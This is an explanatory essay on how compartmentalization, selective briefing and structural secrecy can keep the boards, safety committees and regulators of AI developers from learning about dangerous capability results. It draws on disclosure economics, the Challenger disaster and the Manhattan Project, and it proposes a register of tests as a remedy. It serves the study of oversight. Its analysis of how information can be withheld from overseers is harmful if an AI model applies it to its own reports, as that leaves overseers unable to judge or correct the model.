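# How secrecy and selective briefing can sideline an AI developer's overseers

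## What an overseer must know before it can act

An overseer, or oversight body, is a person or group with the right to supervise, stop or replace the people who run a project. Company boards, safety committees, legislatures and regulators are all overseers. They rarely do the work themselves, so most of what they know about it comes from the people they supervise. This dependence matters at the companies that train the most capable AI models, where a few researchers may know what a new model can do long before any director or official does.

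Suppose a company's board can block the release of any model it considers unsafe. In March a team at the company tests whether an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks, and the model does far better than anyone expected. In April the directors hear about revenue, hiring and the launch date, but not about the test, and they let the launch go ahead. Nobody has told them anything false or taken away their right to block the release. The directors still have formal authority (the recognised right to make a decision), but real authority (effective control over it) has passed to whoever read the test report.

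For the veto to be of any use, the directors have to get through five steps:

1. They learn that a question exists: somebody has run a test whose result bears on the launch.
2. They obtain the evidence, meaning the result and enough about the method to judge it.
3. They understand it, which may take an expert who does not answer to the chief executive.
4. They decide, while there is still time for the decision to matter.
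5. They enforce the decision and find out whether staff have complied.

Directors can usually see a failure at one of the later steps. If they have read a result and cannot agree what to do about it, they know they have a problem and can hire an adviser or call another meeting. They have no reason to do either if they never learn of the question, and the board's minutes will look as though there was nothing to worry about.

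Three practices can interrupt this sequence. One is compartmentalization, or need-to-know, which means giving each person only the information that someone judges their task to require. The organization "reads in" selected people, meaning it formally admits them to a restricted body of information. If nobody has read in the directors, they may never learn that the question exists. The practice can also keep the board from understanding a result, because the engineer best able to explain it may not have permission to discuss it.

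Selective briefing means telling an overseer some relevant facts and omitting others, or briefing under conditions that prevent the overseer from using the information. For example, a slide shown to the board might give the model's average score across twenty tests but omit its score on the network intrusion test. The directors then lack that evidence and misunderstand the evidence they have. Restrictive conditions cause problems later in the sequence. A director who is allowed to read the report only in a closed room, without taking notes or talking to colleagues or a lawyer, has the evidence and may understand it, but cannot get the board to decide on it or enforce anything.

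A capability result is a finding, from a formal test or from use, about what an AI model can do. Withholding one breaks the evidence step if the overseer knows about the test, and the learning step if it does not. Developers often use a model inside the company before releasing it (internal deployment), and an engineer may notice then that it can do something nobody had designed a test for. A rule that every test report must go to the board would miss that observation. A board that can block only releases would also have no power over the internal use.

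### Who oversees a leading AI developer

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Only the Foundation can appoint them, but others can also remove them, according to an update by the campaign group Not For Private Gain. Most directors sit on both boards, including Bret Taylor, who chairs both, and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026. They sit only on the Foundation's board but are non-voting observers on the company's, which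 should let them hear much of what its directors hear.

The Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs, is a committee of the Foundation's board and makes the decisions about particular models. At first it could only make recommendations. Fortune (2024) reported that in September 2024 Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Fortune (2025) described it as a panel of four that could halt a release, and Christiano has since joined. The committee gets its information largely from the people it checks. According to The Decoder, under the 2024 arrangements senior management briefs it on the evaluations for major releases.

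The committee does use its powers. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites Kolter's testimony in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, that its questions and requests for data had held up models on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. This is decent evidence that the committee can obtain information and act on it when it knows about a launch. It is weaker evidence that the committee would learn of a problem in the first place, since management brings major launches to it anyway but may not brief it on a worrying result found months earlier. Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff. Staff who could read raw results would make it less dependent on management's summaries. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he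 hoped to provide expertise and that the rest of the world should judge every AI developer by behaviour it can verify from outside.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on a different body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who have no financial interest in the company and who can select and remove a growing share of its directors through a special class of shares. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) gives the original schedule, under which the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The Trust's appointees became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined. Anthropic's list of directors also includes Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps, Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell.

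The trustees' formal power is to appoint and remove directors and to advise the board and the company's leaders, so a trustee who is worried about one model has to work through the directors. Neil Buddy Shah chairs the Trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined it in July 2026, according to Anthropic. Earlier appointments include Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose background is in law and international affairs. People with such careers can weigh a capability result once someone, presumably an Anthropic executive or a director in most cases, has explained it to them.

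Employees also take part in oversight. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published rules for handling dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group determines whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework does not give the advisory group those responsibilities and largely covers models the company deploys externally. The difference matters to regulators because SB 53 exposes OpenAI to penalties for violating the newer, narrower framework.

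The attorneys general of California and Delaware have a different kind of power over OpenAI. They allowed its 2025 restructuring in return for twenty concessions. These require directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security, and require the company to publish an annual report, which it writes itself, on its progress toward that mission.

Outside evaluators are the newest group. Some are embedded, meaning they have continuing access inside an AI developer, similar to an employee's. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI commentator Zvi, recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026, for a first phase of such work. The evaluators examine and report, but OpenAI decides whether to release. The company also controls much of what they see. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;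 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report reposted by Head Topics, Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objected that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff it has not already approved.

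### Concealment, structure and rules

Since the developer supplies so much of the information in all these arrangements, it matters why an item fails to arrive. An executive could have removed the March test from the April board papers, knowing that the directors would want to see it, which would be deliberate concealment. Under authorised secrecy, someone with the right to make such a rule could have restricted the result to a list of people that did not include the directors. Or the result could have shrunk on its way up, from a forty-page report to a paragraph to half a line in a table, as each manager passed on what seemed important. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that information fails to reach decision-makers because of how an organisation is divided, without anyone intending to hide it.

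Vaughan developed the idea in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, in Columbia Magazine, reports that engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol advised against launching below 53°F, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle lifted off at 36°F and killed its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that NASA managers had suppressed information about the dispute. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she at first shared this view but gave it up. People throughout the programme knew that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints had been damaged on earlier flights. But in the pre-launch reviews, thick packages of engineering charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes by the top level, and the contradictory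 data was lost. Outside safety regulators were independent but inspected rarely, and they heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious. She concluded that the cause was mistake, not misconduct. She also found that the commission had depended on briefings from its investigators. Of the fifteen working engineers who joined the conference call the night before the launch, it heard only the seven who had opposed launching. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly, disliked her account and said, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint has some force, because although Vaughan explains very well why years of reviews stopped nothing, a structural explanation does not settle what the managers owed their engineers that night.

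The directors are equally ignorant in each case, but the remedies differ. Dismissing an executive may end a concealment, but it will not fix a reporting chain that compresses everything. If an authorised rule keeps the directors out, the list of people it admits needs to change. These causes can also overlap. For example, an executive may use a genuine security rule to keep an unwelcome result from the board, and only evidence about motive will then distinguish concealment from ordinary use of the rule.

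There can be good reasons for authorised secrecy. In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar David Pozen (2010) lists four given by defenders of government secrecy: it keeps useful information from adversaries, lets officials deliberate candidly, protects privacy, and takes fewer resources than deciding case by case what to disclose. Most of these are stronger reasons for keeping information from the world at large than for keeping a result from the body whose job is to judge it, although each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

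### Shallow and deep secrets

Pozen himself is interested in whether the people outside a secret know that it exists. A secret is shallow if they know that someone is withholding information but not what the information is, and deep if they do not know that there is anything to withhold. He takes the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. In his example, a boss holds a closed meeting about an employee's performance. What the boss says there is a shallow secret if the employee hears about the meeting, and a deep one if she has no idea that it took place.

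With the shallow secret, she can ask what happened, complain if the boss refuses to tell her, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. A deep secret leaves her with no reason to look and nothing to name in a question. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) similarly notes that people who use freedom-of-information law have difficulty requesting information that they do not know exists. A board that knows about the network-intrusion test can demand the result, hold up the launch until it comes, and learn something even from a refusal.

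Any board should also ask a general question, such as whether there is anything else it ought to know. But the answer depends on what the person answering thinks worth mentioning, and selective briefing and structural secrecy distort that judgement. As Pozen's discussion of how broadly to define a secret suggests, hardly anything is a deep secret if it is described broadly enough. Everyone in the Second World War could assume that the US government was developing weapons, but hardly anyone outside it could have anticipated an atomic one. Similarly, directors who know that their company tests its models have no real notice of a particular test or its result.

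Depth is therefore a matter of degree, and Pozen measures it by how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The sort of person can matter more than the number. In his example, a plan by the Central Intelligence Agency to assassinate a foreign leader stays well hidden while only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know of it. Telling a handful of Justice Department lawyers could change the outcome, because their first duty is to the law. Similarly, an AI company might act differently on a result if the general counsel has seen it as well as the team that wants to ship the model. Timing also matters, because directors who hear of the March test the day after the launch can no longer use it to decide whether to launch.

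Pozen wrote about governments, where it is hard to say exactly who a secret is being kept from. This is easier to tell in a company, with a few executives on one side and a board on the other, so Scheppele's original two-party picture fits rather well. But that picture covers only intentional concealment, and structural secrecy can leave a board just as unaware without anyone keeping a secret.

He recommends reducing a secret's depth by disclosing that it exists and the rules for keeping it, while protecting its contents. A developer could do something similar by sending its board a list of every dangerous-capability test, with the date and the name of the person who holds the result. The list would reveal little to a thief and would let directors ask about specific tests. It would not cover what engineers noticed while using the model, unless someone was also assigned to record it.

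## Why an executive may keep results from a board

A list of tests is useful only if executives would otherwise withhold some results. Economists have worked out when people withhold information, mostly by studying salesmen, managers and investors, and their arguments apply fairly well to safety results. In these arguments, an executive may withhold results without being malicious, simply because she prefers a different decision from the one the board would make if it knew what she knows.

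### How information shifts authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard economic treatment of the subject, models a superior, such as a board, who has the right to choose among several projects, and a subordinate, such as an executive, who recommends one. Both investigate the projects. The board has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. The executive has probability e of learning the same. If the board knows what the projects are worth, it picks the one it likes best, whatever the executive recommends. If only the executive knows, she recommends her own favourite and the board accepts it, because some of the alternatives are very bad and a blind choice could be worse. If neither knows, they do nothing.

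The executive therefore effectively decides a share (1−E)e of cases. Suppose e is 0.9. If E is 0.6, her share is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the board decides most cases. If E falls to 0.1, her share rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the bylaws are unchanged and the board can still overrule her on anything.

How much the board loses depends on how closely its interests match the executive's. Aghion and Tirole measure this by the fraction of its best possible payoff that the board can expect when the executive's preferred project goes ahead. If that fraction is 0.9, the fall in E lowers the board's expected payoff only from 0.92 of the maximum to 0.83, leaving aside the effort of investigating. If the fraction is 0.5, the payoff drops from 0.78 to about 0.5. Directors who agree with their chief executive about nearly everything therefore lose little by knowing less, which is a good reason to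 delegate. The danger is that they will stay just as uninformed about a launch where a test has gone badly and her interests differ from theirs.

E and e also affect each other. An executive works harder to find things out when she expects to get her way, so in the example e would rise above 0.9 as the board withdrew, and her share would end up between 0.81 and 0.90. Aghion and Tirole count this extra initiative as a benefit of a less informed superior. They contrast it with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what the wrong action is and closer checking improves behaviour. Safety testing resembles both cases, because everyone knows beforehand that the company should not launch a dangerous model, but discovering that a model is dangerous may take initiative.

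An executive who already knows nearly everything has little to gain from pointing the board to the right file, and she could lose a good deal of control by doing so. Aghion and Tirole consider a subordinate who holds background information that would make her superior's own investigation easier. She gains from passing it on only if the superior's preferred choice would give her a larger fraction of her own best payoff than e, the probability that she knows the facts herself. If e is 0.9, she must expect the board's choice to be worth more than nine-tenths as much to her as her own.

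A board can be poorly informed even when the executive withholds nothing. Aghion and Tirole list overload, urgent decisions and shared responsibility among the causes, the last because each owner tends to check less when several split the gains from checking. They note that directors who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have no choice but to approve the annual report. A safety committee that first hears of an AI model a few days before its launch is in much the same position.

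An uninformed board still has some protection. In the basic version of the theory, the executive's preferred project never harms the board. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm it, and suppose that the executive can prove which project that is. The board can then refuse to approve anything until she has ruled out the harmful one. This puts the burden of proof on the executive, and whether it works depends on what the board concludes when she offers none.

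### What a board can infer from silence

The classic argument is that a board should assume the worst about results an executive withholds. It comes from Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and from Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, who credits Grossman with essentially the same argument. Milgrom's example is a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the customer buys. He can withhold any of it but cannot falsify it, perhaps because the customer can ask for a demonstration or because the law punishes false advertising. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the purchase.

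Suppose a board knows that staff have tested a model and that the executive has the score. Every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, a higher score means a safer model, and the executive wants the board's estimate to be as high as possible. If executives always kept quiet, the board would estimate 0.5, so any executive with a score above 0.5 would do better to show it. Once they all do, silence means a score below 0.5, and the board's estimate falls to 0.25. Executives with scores above 0.25 then have a reason to show theirs too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an executive with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by showing it.

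The board can treat a vague answer in the same way. If the executive reports only that the model scored "at least 0.3", the board should assume it scored exactly 0.3, because she would have named a higher figure if she had one. When the board takes this attitude, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", the executive does best to disclose everything, and the board needs no investigators of its own.

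Milgrom acknowledged that this relies on a strong assumption. His customer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know", so the customer can always detect an omission. He suggested that someone might drop this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not do so himself.

He did study a customer who can take in only some of the data. The salesman can then show the most favourable items and leave out the rest, even though the customer knows he is doing so. Suppose a board has time for three results out of twenty, and the executive shows it 0.97, 0.95 and 0.93. The directors can infer that the other seventeen are no higher than 0.93. If the scores are independent and all values are equally likely, they should expect the worst of the seventeen to be about 0.05. They can tell that the unseen results probably include something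 bad, but not whether it concerns network intrusion or something harmless. Selective briefing can therefore work even on sceptical directors if they are short of time and let the executive choose what they read.

### How a missing test gives cover to a bad one

Outsiders often do not know whether there is anything to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered managers with information, such as a forecast of annual earnings, whose release would affect the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his theory, these managers have no trade secret to protect but can still withhold bad news, because investors cannot be sure that a silent manager has any news.

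An executive can also withhold a low safety score when the board isn't sure that staff ran the test. Suppose the board thinks the probability that they ran it is p. If they did not, she has nothing to show. If they did, she can show the score or pretend that there isn't one. Let t be the board's estimate of the score when she shows none. She will show any score above t, because it raises the estimate, and hide any score below t.

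The board therefore hears nothing in two situations. With probability 1−p nobody ran the test, and the board's best guess about the model is the overall average, 1/2. With probability pt somebody ran it and the score was below t, and such scores average t/2. If the board reasons correctly, its estimate after silence is the average of these two guesses, weighted by their probabilities:

t = [(1−p)(1/2) + pt(t/2)] / [(1−p) + pt]

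Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1−p)t − (1−p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1−p) / (1 + √(1−p))

For p = 0.75, the square root is 1/2, so t is 1/3. The executive hides every score below 1/3, and the hidden scores average 1/6. If the board approves any model it estimates at 0.3 or more, it approves when it hears nothing, because its estimate is then 1/3. Nine in ten of the hidden scores are below 0.3, and the board would have refused those models had it seen the scores. Of all models, tested and untested, the board approves 22.5% despite a hidden score that would have failed them.

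The directors are reasoning correctly. In half of the cases where the executive is silent, she is hiding nothing, and the directors' estimate is right on average. The result depends little on the executive's ambition. If she cared only about approval, and so hid nothing above 0.3, the board would still estimate about 0.33 after silence and would still approve.

| Board's belief that staff ran the test (p) | Scores below this stay hidden (t) | Average hidden score | Does the board approve on silence, with a bar of 0.3? |
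|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 | Yes |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.12 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.05 | No |
| 1 | 0 | None | No |

Silence no longer clears this bar once p exceeds about 0.82. As p approaches 0, the executive can hide nearly every result below 0.5. In Pozen's terms, the secret is shallow at p = 1 and gets deeper as p falls.

The cutoff t, below which the executive hides scores, depends on how often the board believes models are tested, and that belief may be wrong. Suppose a developer tests every one of its models but its directors think it tests three in four. The executive still hides scores below 1/3, but now every model without a reported score has a hidden low one. The board still estimates that these models score 1/3 on average, when the true average is 1/6. Directors who have only a rough idea of how much testing goes on would find it hard to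 notice this error.

Need-to-know rules can let an executive hide a bad score in the same way, even when everyone knows about the test. Suppose that in a quarter of cases, whatever the score, a genuine security rule forbids her to show it to directors. The algebra is the same, except that p is now the chance that she is free to share the score. If the score is bad and no rule applies, she can stay silent and let the directors assume that a rule forbids her to share it.

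These results rest on two main assumptions: that the board can verify whatever the executive shows it, and that directors draw the right conclusion from silence. If she can change a 0.2 to a 0.8 without anyone noticing, the board learns very little from what she discloses and needs the raw test records. If a trusting board treated a silent executive's model as average, it would estimate 0.5, and she could hide every score below 0.5 instead of only those below 1/3. Directors also have to be willing to act on an inference, which may mean delaying a profitable launch because of a document nobody has sent them. Whether real directors do this is an empirical question, and the boards of Boeing and Theranos relied heavily on their executives.

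Outside news can change whether an executive gains by withholding a result. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that when investors learn bad news independently, managers may respond with information showing that things are not as bad as feared, and so reveal that they had been withholding it. For example, an executive might withhold a score of 0.25 because the board's estimate is 1/3. If an outside researcher then finds a flaw in the model that lowers the estimate to 0.1, she has a reason to release the score, but the date on the test report will show how long she has had it.

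Whether people disclose evidence also depends on what they stand to gain. Gao and Lu (2024) study an investor who may have found evidence about a company, takes a position in its stock, and then decides what to publish. This investor always discloses the initial evidence, even though the market cannot tell whether he has any. Presumably this is because someone who has bet on a fall in the price wants people to hear bad news. Dye's executive hides low scores because she gains only from a high estimate. A tester inside the company whose standing depends on finding faults would have less reason to hide them, but she would need a way to reach the board.

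### What a register of tests would do

A reliable register of tests run would remove the doubt that Dye's executive exploits. If a test is on the register, the board knows she has the result (p is 1). It can then take her silence as a sign of a bad result, as Grossman and Milgrom described, so she withholds nothing (t is 0). If the test isn't on the register, p is 0 and the board knows she has no result to hide. An honest executive benefits too, because the board no longer marks down her untested models on suspicion.

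The list of tests already described, which contains no scores, would be enough. Staff should enter each test before it begins, when nobody knows the result, and someone other than the executive should control the entries. If she can add them afterwards, she can leave out the tests that went badly, and p for those tests is again whatever the directors guess.

*Not Only What But also When* extends Dye's theory to disclosure over time. Its example is a pharmaceutical company that receives trial results before regulatory approval and need not publish them promptly, so investors have to guess at the results in the meantime. The company may also delay one result in case a better one arrives later. An AI developer could similarly hold back a poor score while it retrains the model and tests it again. With a dated register, the board would see both tests and could ask about the earlier one.

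However, with a register in place, an executive who can no longer hide a bad score may prefer not to test at all. In the example, an untested model has an estimate of 0.5 and always clears a bar of 0.3, whereas a tested one clears it only 70% of the time. The board therefore has to specify which tests staff must run, and refuse to approve a launch without them. This also partly addresses Aghion and Tirole's worry about initiative, because the required tests no longer depend on the executive's enthusiasm.

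A register would let directors choose what they read, though it would not give them more time to read. In the example of twenty results, they could ask for the network intrusion test by name and skip the three flattering ones. If a security rule keeps them from opening the file, they can at least see from the register which rule to challenge, but they still cannot judge the model until someone gives them access.

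### Why a friendlier board may learn more

Directors advise an executive as well as judge her proposals, and to advise her well they need to know what problems she faces. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, argue that when a chief executive shares what she knows, the directors give better advice but also become better able to overrule her. She may therefore tell an independent board less, because it monitors her more closely.

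In Adams and Ferreira's 2005 working paper, the chief executive knows which set of projects is worth examining, and the board can contribute its own expertise only if it knows this too. The board also decides how hard to try to take control of the choice of project, and it tries harder when it is informed because it has more to gain from deciding. The chief executive wants a somewhat different project from the one shareholders want, and she also values control for its own sake.

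Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that good advice is worth 3 to the chief executive and keeping control is worth 20. A friendly board would overrule her 10% of the time if she told it nothing and 20% of the time if she told it everything. Openness costs her 10% of 20, which is 2, so she shares. A stricter board would overrule her 30% of the time in ignorance and 60% with the facts. Openness now costs her 6, and she keeps quiet. The stricter board intervenes more often than the friendly one, but without knowing what it is doing. (The full theory also credits her with a small gain when a board that does overrule her has the facts, which makes her slightly more willing to talk.)

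The case for a friendly board holds only when the chief executive cares moderately about control. If she cares little, she shares information even with a fully independent board, so shareholders should appoint one. If she cares a great deal, the board might have to become so lax to win her confidence that shareholders do better with a strict board that she tells nothing. The case for a friendly board is also stronger when she is usually the only one who has the information.

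The theory has a further limit when applied to safety, because Adams and Ferreira judge boards by what they do for shareholders, which leaves out harm to people outside the company. A friendly board obtains information by being less likely to intervene. That trade may be worthwhile when directors mostly help a chief executive make better decisions. But when a test suggests that a model is dangerous and she wants to release it anyway, a board that won't stop her gains very little from hearing the result in confidence. In an extension of the theory, Adams and Ferreira let the directors share some of the chief executive's preferences about projects. The directors then give more candid advice, but they also choose a worse project for shareholders when they take control.

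The argument against strict oversight is therefore strongest for a board that depends on the chief executive for its facts, gives advice she wants, and would still act on a serious warning. Independent access to information weakens the argument by making the board less dependent on her. Adams and Ferreira find that as it becomes less likely that only the chief executive has the relevant information, fewer firms do better with a friendly board. They expect this effect from rules such as the American requirement, introduced after the Enron scandal, that chief executives certify their companies' financial statements. They warn that making a board more independent without giving it better access to information is not enough to improve governance.

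Adams and Ferreira argue that a board can't simply punish a chief executive for failing to share information, because directors may not know what information they need and a chief executive who stays silent may have nothing to report. In Dye's theory, too, the executive is protected by doubt about whether there is anything to report. A register would remove that doubt for the tests it lists, so a board could treat failure to produce a listed result as misconduct.

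Another remedy is to assign advice and supervision to different people, as in countries such as Germany, where a management board runs the company and a separate supervisory board checks it. In the working paper, the chief executive talks freely to the advisers as long as they do not pass on what she says. If she values control enough, she tells the supervisors nothing, so they can intervene effectively only when they have learned the facts themselves. If c is 0.8, they intervene on average a fifth as much as they would with full information. Adams and Ferreira suggest that audit committees resemble supervisory boards and should be fully independent.

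OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is more a supervisor than an adviser, so it has less to gain from being friendly with the chief executive and more to gain from seeing results directly. But supervision and advice are not fully separate at OpenAI, because its two boards share most of their members. A chief executive who expects what she says to be passed on may be guarded with everyone. The committee would depend less on her candour if embedded evaluators could report to it directly.

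## The Manhattan Project: who was kept from knowing, and what they could not do

The executives in these theories decide result by result what to withhold. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project to build an atomic bomb, seldom had to, because the rules he enforced kept information from nearly everyone from the start. President Franklin Roosevelt had approved uranium research in October 1939 because he would not risk Hitler alone having atomic bombs, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010). The Army took over in 1942 and created the Manhattan District. It built a laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the bombs, plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. By the end of the war Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*. Very few of the legislators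 who voted for the money knew what it was for.

### Groves's rules

The civilian committee in charge of uranium research adopted compartmentalization in 1940, before Groves took command, copying the armed services. On 11 March 1942 Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed wartime research, to press on under "absolute secrecy". The historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *Documents from Restricted Data* that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the existence of a secret project. Pozen calls a secret of this kind a deep secret.

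The Army applied need-to-know to almost everything. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official history by the National Counterintelligence Center, describes the daily practice. Employees worked in small teams and could not inspect or discuss other teams' work. Managers split up blueprints so that nobody could tell from one sheet what a plant was for, had equipment made in one place and assembled in another, and divided orders for raw materials among several suppliers. At one Oak Ridge plant, officials gave workers a plausible but misleading account of what they were making.

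Even the project's laboratories needed written terms to exchange information with each other. In June 1943 Groves met J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, and Arthur Compton, who headed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. They agreed that the two laboratories would share only data that helped both, and they named the people who could share it. The terms barred exchanges about production reactors, weapons and timetables. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried that the terms might be too strict, and within weeks Oppenheimer was troubled by the poor contact with other sites.

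Oppenheimer won an exception inside Los Alamos. Most of his scientists wanted to discuss everything with one another, and in a memo of 21 June 1943 he sought a compromise between them and Groves. He insisted on weekly colloquia. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), senior scientists wore white badges that admitted them to his lectures on the project's progress and its hardest problems. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue badges and heard only what their jobs required.

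Groves later defended his policy of compartmentalization as "the very heart of security" and as a way to improve efficiency "by making our people stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. He said it applied "to everyone, including members of the Executive Department, military personnel and members of Congress", and that nobody was to have access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position".

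Excluding legislators stretches the idea of need-to-know a long way. A welder can do his job without knowing what will flow through the pipe, but a legislator has to judge whether the plant is worth building, so on an ordinary reading of the rule he needs to know a good deal. Groves could exclude him only if he or his superiors judged for themselves what a legislator's job required. AI developers with need-to-know rules are in a similar position towards their boards.

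### The few who supervised the project

Groves did have overseers. Bush dealt with Roosevelt, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, worked under Bush. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, were responsible for the project within the War Department. Groves reported regularly to a small Military Policy Committee, which Bush chaired, and to a Top Policy Group of the most senior officials. These people knew what he was building and could have replaced him.

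Much of what they heard about it came from Groves himself. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science and History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, he said that he briefed Marshall in a page or less, after three or four drafts, and avoided any word Marshall might not understand, such as "fission". He said he did this to save a busy man's time, and no doubt it did. It also resembles the compression Vaughan found in NASA's launch reviews, except that here one man did all of it and knew exactly what he had left out.

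Groves also recalled that from about December 1944 Stimson relied on him and stopped dealing with Bush, who talked too long and had opinions on strategy. If so, Stimson gave up an adviser who understood the science and had his own access to the president. But Groves is an interested witness. Wellerstein warns in *The Most Awful Responsibility* that Groves justified himself "to a fault" in a similar interview in the early 1960s.

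The choice of targets is good evidence of what an informed overseer could do. Groves said in that interview that Kyoto "would have been the first city bombed". Stimson knew it was on the list and had it removed because he thought destroying Japan's old capital would embitter the Japanese for a generation. He secured Truman's agreement again on 24 July 1945, less than two weeks before the first attack, and Groves was still complaining of "interference" nearly twenty years later.

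### Congress

Congress could have stopped the project by refusing to pay for it. At first the War Department didn't have to ask for money, because it used funds Congress had already approved for the Army's engineers and for a budget line called "Expediting Production". By early 1944 this was no longer practical, because the project's leaders expected to need at least $600 million for the next fiscal year. Roosevelt told Stimson, Bush and Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties.

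On 18 February 1944 Stimson, Bush and Marshall met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, majority leader John McCormack and minority leader Joseph Martin in Rayburn's office. Stimson gave the project's history and cost, Bush described how destructive the bomb was likely to be, and Marshall explained its place in Allied strategy. In June Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four senators: Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. The legislators promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose.

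In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how Congress approved $800 million for the bomb in 1944 under the heading of expediting production. She read the floor debates in both houses and found nobody asking about it. The participants had tried to keep the arrangement out of the written record. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and told not to say where he was going, even to his staff.

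So seven of the 531 members made the decision for Congress. Because they were its elected leaders, learned what the weapon was, and agreed to the secrecy, it is harder to claim that the Army simply deceived the legislature. But they could do little with what they knew. Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the meeting, and Thomas had never heard of fission. Neither man could ask an aide to check the estimates, and putting the matter to a vote would have revealed the project.

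Other members of Congress knew that something secret was going on but could not find out what. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, reported their impatience to Stimson on 25 February 1945. Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project by then employed 120,000 people and that members were hearing about it from their constituents. Two weeks earlier, he had asked a House subcommittee for more money in a closed session. He told its members that the project was extremely secret, was vital to winning the war and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several further questions, and the members raised no objection.

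Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the subcommittee for military appropriations, was harder to satisfy. He often turned up at military sites to look for waste, and the War Department had already talked him out of a visit around the end of 1943. On 23 February 1945 he wrote to Stimson about rumours that scientists had sold the president on "breaking down the atom" and that a barrel of the product would burn Berlin for a year. Engel thought this far-fetched. He said he would fight the budget and air the rumours in public unless someone gave him an explanation.

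The next day Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified people backed it and excellent companies were doing the work. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the department was spending public money on, and would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

Engel had some leverage, because the House was due to debate the funds that Wednesday. Patterson advised Stimson to show him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which Patterson thought would satisfy him "for the time being". This briefing would have been selective even though it contained no false figures. Engel could have checked whether the Army was overpaying for roads, but not whether it needed them, because that depended on what the plants were for.

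Stimson and John Taber, another Republican on the Appropriations Committee, then persuaded Engel not to object in the debate and promised him a visit. In May 1945 Groves and the district engineer guided Engel, Taber and three other members of the committee around Oak Ridge for two days. The five members came back convinced the money was well spent. Groves wrote that they even asked whether he needed more money. However, Edmondson found no record of what Engel thought and advises caution about Groves's account.

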